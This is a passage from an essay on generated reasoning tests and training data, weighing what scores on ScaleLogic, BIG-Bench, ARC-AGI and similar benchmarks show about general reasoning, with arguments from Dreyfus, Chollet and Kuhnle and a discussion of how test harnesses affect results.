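The gain of about 27 percent that He and colleagues report on BIG-Bench Extra Hard is relative, and amounts to about 3 points. Always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1 percent. The trained model clearly beat that baseline on seven of the 23 tasks, compared with three before training, so it had learned a little.

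The gain on BIG-Bench Hard is larger, at 9.3 points, but it falls to 2.8 points when the prompt includes three solved examples (70.4 percent for the original model and 73.2 for the trained one). Many of the training topics also came from a language model that had been shown one problem from each BIG-Bench Hard task. He and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that topics of one or two words are unlikely to leak test questions, but the model still practiced skills known to be needed for the test. The GSM8K result is better evidence of transfer because the topics did not come from that benchmark.

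Their other experiments help explain the gains. With the total number of problems fixed, training on problems from 400 generators gave a score of 75.2 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9 percent for 100 generators and 71.2 percent for 25. When Claude supplied its own answers instead of writing programs to compute or check them, the score was 68.8 percent. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, all these ways of checking answers gave scores between 14.2 and 14.6 percent.

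### An experiment with the missing controls

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included the kinds of control that the other studies lacked. Its generator, ScaleLogic, writes facts and rules in made-up words, such as "Alice is dopra" and "Anyone who is dopra is velik", then gives four possible conclusions, only one of which follows from the rules. For each of the others, the program builds a complete proof and then breaks it by removing or reversing one piece, so a model can't easily reject a conclusion without looking for its proof.

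The researchers can set the depth of the proofs and the kind of logic separately. The simplest version has only if-then rules. Richer versions add "and", then "not", then "or", and finally rules about anyone. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on these problems and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics and science. Its average score rose from 49.4 percent to at most 52.0 percent with if-then rules alone and to 60.1 percent with the richest logic. When both kinds of training ran for about 100 steps, the gains were 2.3 and 6.3 points, so the kind of problem matters as well as the amount of training.

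The controls all used the richest logic, with proofs of depth 8. One model learned to imitate correct written proofs (*supervised* training). Two others went through the same reinforcement learning, but one received rewards for using the right format and the other received them at random.

| Training | ScaleLogic test (%) | Average of eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Supervised, on written proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |
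| Rewards for format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Random rewards | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |

Rewards for format changed nothing, so the gain of 6.3 points came from learning to answer correctly. The supervised model did best on ScaleLogic but lost half of its ability on other tasks. It had learned to write proofs of about seven steps, while the model rewarded for correct answers wrote about 50. The supervised model may have kept writing short solutions to problems that need more work.

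Longer answers could also explain part of the successful model's gain, because its average answer grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens during training. Qwen3 has a thinking mode that writes long reasoning before answering, and the researchers trained the model with this mode off. They don't compare the trained model with the same model with thinking on, so it isn't clear how much of the gain was a new ability and how much came from the model returning to the long reasoning it could already produce.

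Training on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy every clause in a list, raised the average to 54.1 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for ScaleLogic after a similar number of training steps. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice on hard problems that a program can check, and less from ScaleLogic in particular.

### Generated text in early training

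*Reasoning Core* tests generated data at an earlier stage, when a model is still learning from ordinary text. Its generators cover planning, logic, grammar, cause and effect, and equations. The researchers trained very small models, with fewer than 100 million parameters, on half a billion tokens of ordinary text plus between 10 and 100 percent as much generated data.

The models did better on PlatinumBench, a set of 15 reasoning tasks, and the best mixture had half as much generated data as ordinary text. But the researchers measured *loss*, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answers, rather than how many answers the models got right. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1 to 2 percent, the loss falls by about 0.7, but the model's own answer is still usually wrong. The researchers chose loss because models this small often fail to follow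 instructions, which makes accuracy unreliable.

The mixed models also trained on more text, and no model received the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text, so some of the improvement may come from quantity alone. The researchers reply that generated text costs almost nothing, while web text is limited. That is a good reason to use generated text, but it doesn't show whether generated problems teach reasoning better than additional ordinary text would.

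### Good practice and a good test

A generator can be useful for training without being a good test of ability. *RLVE* (2025), which introduces a set of 400 training generators, uses sorting as an example. Nobody needs a language model to sort a list, because an ordinary program does it faster and without mistakes. But training a model to work through the steps may teach it habits that help with other problems. For this purpose, only the model's later performance on those problems matters, not its sorting score.

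A generated dataset can be more useful for testing than for training, or the reverse. WikidataSyntheticQA is good for identifying better methods, but a model trained only on its strings of facts would probably do badly on real questions. Even a model trained only on SQuAD does poorly on other reading tests. Training on CLadder helped open models on CounterBench, but commercial models with high CLadder scores did no better than guessing on CounterBench.

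Faults in a generator also affect training and testing differently. If a checking program rejects every answer to a problem, the training method that He and colleagues used skips that problem, because it learns only from differences between successful and unsuccessful attempts. The same fault in a test lowers every model's score.

In the ScaleLogic experiments, the supervised model and the model trained with rewards for correct answers both scored at least 90 percent on the generated test, but their averages on other tasks were 32 points apart. Wang and colleagues also gave ScaleLogic problems to six much larger models that had not been trained on them. At depth 28, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 40 percent, where guessing would score 25. Only one of the six, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, matched it. The small model would therefore rank above DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4-mini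 by ScaleLogic score, but this mostly reflects its training on such problems and is very weak evidence that it reasons better.

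## When does a score support a claim about general reasoning?

Suppose a model correctly answers 95 percent of the questions from a generator of family stories, and someone concludes that it can reason. That conclusion depends on four premises, which the table lists with an example of how each could be false.

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The questions require the skill. | Most of the stories state the answer outright, so there is nothing to infer. |
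| No shorter route gives the same answers. | "Grandfather" is right whenever a story names four people. |
| The skill is the same outside the artificial world. | The model can't follow a real letter about "my late husband's eldest". |
| The skills in the test represent reasoning as a whole. | The model chains family relations well but can't plan a journey or weigh evidence. |

All four have to hold. If the doubts about them are independent, someone who is 90 percent sure of each should be about 66 percent sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴).

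Better generator design can do much to establish the first two premises. For example, a simple classifier scored 87 percent on CLadder, which shows that the dataset allows shorter routes to the answer, and better sampling could reduce that problem. The other two premises concern the world outside the generator, so no change to the generator can establish them.

### Dreyfus's objection to small worlds

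Hubert Dreyfus disputed the premise that a skill is the same outside the artificial world. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he discussed SHRDLU and similar programs, whose makers hoped to master one small world, then a larger one, and eventually the everyday one. Dreyfus replied that a microworld isn't a small piece of the everyday world, because a real piece, such as business, depends on the rest. To understand a sale, a person has to know what people want, what counts as a promise and why someone might lie. Microworlds are kept manageable by leaving out these connections, and adding more microworlds doesn't restore them.

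A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks they owned, and it would then answer questions about those blocks. Dreyfus quoted the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who pointed out that the program only checked for a label. It made no connection between owning a block and buying it, lending it or objecting when someone takes it. Generated tests have the same gap. When Jeff gives Daniel the milk in a bAbI story, the only thing that changes is who has the milk, whether it was a gift or a loan.

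One reply is that Dreyfus was criticizing a plan for building intelligence, while a test only has to detect an ability. Nobody needs to read single letters on a white card in daily life, but a person who can't make out the letters on an optician's chart will also have trouble with road signs, because both take sharp eyesight. Passing the eye test, however, doesn't show that the person can drive.

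Kuhnle gives a reason to expect scores for some reasoning skills to generalize beyond the test. Counting follows the same rules whatever the objects are, so a test of counting can use plain shapes and avoid the difficulty of recognizing real things. This argument is convincing for skills whose rules someone can write down in full, such as counting or chaining family relations. It is much weaker for bAbI's task about motives. In that task a hungry character looks for food because a rule requires it, but nobody has a complete list of rules for why people do things.

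Dreyfus's objection also applies less to today's language models than to the networks of 2015, which learned about giving only from bAbI's stories. A language model has already learned from ordinary text how giving relates to debts and birthdays, so the small world limits the range of test questions without limiting the model's knowledge.

### Two reasons for testing a model

Kuhnle separates two kinds of evaluation. In *application-focused* evaluation, the goal is to find the best system for a particular job, such as estimating the size of crowds. In that case the test should use photographs of crowds, and even a small improvement is worth having. *Capability-focused* evaluation tests whether a model has an ability, such as counting. A simulator's abstract pictures suit this better, because the researcher can control every detail. Kuhnle recommends starting from the assumption that the model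 lacks the ability, and expects a clear result, with a score either about 100 percent or well below it.

Kuhnle argues that much of the confusion about benchmarks comes from using one dataset both to represent a real application and to isolate an ability. Questions that paid workers write about photographs don't come from any real application and are too uncontrolled to isolate an ability. He calls such data semi-artificial.

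By the capability standard, a score of 95 percent on the family stories is hard to interpret. The model may have learned the rules and make occasional mistakes, or it may use a rule of thumb that works 95 percent of the time. If most of the mistakes are in stories with a stepmother, the rule of thumb is more likely, and researchers can check by generating a thousand such stories.

Kuhnle warns that a phrase like "intelligent behaviour" is too vague to guide the design of a test. His method supports only narrow claims, such as that a model can count scattered shapes. He doesn't offer it as a guarantee about real applications, let alone about reasoning as a whole.

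### Chollet: skill that a designer can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that even a perfect score can be poor evidence of intelligence, using chess as his main example. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers hoped that building a chess champion would teach them about thinking in general. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the work had taught them little beyond how to build a chess program. People need general abilities to play chess well, but a computer can play well without them.

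Chollet describes two ways to get a high score from a system that generalizes poorly. Designers can build their own knowledge of the task into the system, or they can give it unlimited training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by repeating the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data, this program could master any video game, but it could handle only small variations on what it has stored. A public generator provides the unlimited data such a program needs.

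He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. If two systems with the same prior knowledge reach the same score on a new task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. On this view, interpreting the 95 percent on family stories requires knowing how many stories the model trained on and how much prior knowledge its designers built in.

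Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the matching output, and the solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. In one puzzle, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

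He wrote most of the puzzles by hand. He argued that if a single program had generated them all, a developer who worked out that program could solve every puzzle, and that the program would presumably be simple, since its author had to write it. The handwritten rules that solved nearly all of bAbI are a good example of this problem.

But Chollet objected only to fixed generators. He acknowledged that writing puzzles by hand is slow and may not produce enough variety. He proposed instead a "teacher" program that keeps learning to invent new tasks, suited to the system under test and based on material from the real world. He also suggested letting a solver request new examples of a puzzle until it could solve them reliably, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. That test would require a generator for every puzzle.

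In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet wrote that he had not established whether ARC scores predict performance on anything else, and he called his claims about what solving ARC would mean "highly speculative".

### How ARC has fared

In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine learning method that could make real progress on ARC. Its successors are ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. Results have improved quickly:

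| Version | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original) | no workable method in 2019 | 84–89% for three leading models, on public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% for the best competition entry of 2025 | 91.25% for the best competition entry |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | under 1% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

The 24 percent comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and an annual competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles this year. The early scores on the games come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

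The ARC-AGI-3 result comes closest to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the games record how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that the model learns new games efficiently, but it doesn't fully meet Chollet's definition, which also counts prior knowledge. He recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and a model trained on much of the internet has very different prior knowledge from a person.

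Competition entries also include a lot of their developers' knowledge. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so in Chollet's terms, part of the score measures Frieder's knowledge.

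### One rule, five uses

Solving an ARC puzzle means drawing one grid, and a model might do that without understanding the rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested this by also asking the model to write a program for the rule, judge which of five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backward from an output to a possible input.

This required generators for Chollet's handmade puzzles, which other researchers had already written for all 400 public training puzzles. Writing them took judgment. In one puzzle, every grid is three cells wide and the position of a gray cell determines the color of its row. One generator kept the width at three, while another also produced wider grids divided into three zones. Both rules fit the examples, but a solver would have little reason to guess the one with zones.

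Five leading models solved 63 to 89 percent of the original puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 percent. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 85 percent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44 percent of the time. Beger and colleagues report this kind of baseline for each model. They also found that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. But each use of the rule took place in a separate session, so the model had to work it out again every time. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

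Beger and colleagues base their interpretation on a 2025 argument by Mancoridis and colleagues. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, and the questions are chosen to catch those misunderstandings. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so the same questions can miss the problem. This is an objection to the premise that the questions require the skill, since people may need understanding to answer a question that a model can answer without it.

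The argument assumes that people who solve a puzzle could also do the other five tasks. That is plausible, but Beger and colleagues didn't formally study it. They did check that at least one of two or three team members could draw the correct output for each of 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 percent of the time.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

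Researchers call this question *construct validity*, a term from psychology, where tests often measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, 18.5 percent of which were about reasoning. Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

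Generated tests usually have better definitions, because a program has to specify every step. CLEVR defines exactly what "behind" means and which operations each question uses. Giving those operations a name such as "visual reasoning" is harder to justify.

One way to check whether benchmarks measure the ability they are named for is to compare how they rank models. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in a similar order, and a benchmark of something else, such as knowledge, should rank them less similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Among benchmarks of abilities, those named for different abilities often ranked models as similarly as those named for the same ability. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other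 tests of bias.

The tests may rank models alike mostly because the models differ so much in size. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. The agreement could also mean that the tests all reflect one general ability, which would support the premise that a few skills can represent reasoning as a whole.

Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim well, so a sprint time is some indication of fitness. But it isn't a good measure for someone who has only practiced sprints. Likewise, a correlation among models that haven't trained for a test doesn't apply to a model that has, such as the small model trained on ScaleLogic.

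### From a low score to inability

Someone who concludes from a 5 percent score that a model can't reason also relies on four premises:

- The questions have answers, and the answer key is right.
- The model needs only the skill, and no other ability, to give its answer.
- The conditions of the test let the model do its best.
- A wrong answer means that the skill is missing, not that the model uses it unreliably or has reached some other limit.

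Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles violated the first of these. Benchmarks often require other abilities. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent require answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries.

Test conditions can greatly affect a score, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the games, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low score to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all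 six levels with the new settings.

The settings could be seen as giving the model extra help. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings fair if any customer can use them, but not software made for the benchmark. This distinction is sensible because such software adds its developer's knowledge of the test.

At its "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the harness preserved its reasoning. The lower score is therefore evidence about how well the model takes notes, not evidence that it can't work out the games.

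People can also do badly on a problem without lacking the ability to reason. Chollet cites research in which people were good at finding a short route through a small set of points but did worse than a very simple computer method at finding the longest route. They understood both problems, but their performance depended on how well each one suited human perception. A model's strengths may be equally uneven.

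A claim that a system cannot do something, such as the one the bAbI paper makes about any learner that fails one of its tasks, must hold across different amounts of training, prompts and settings. A single clear success under fair conditions refutes it.

Low scores are most informative when the questions are small. A failure on SCAN's "jump twice" has fewer possible causes than an error in a list of 1,023 moves, because the answer's length and format cannot explain the failure.
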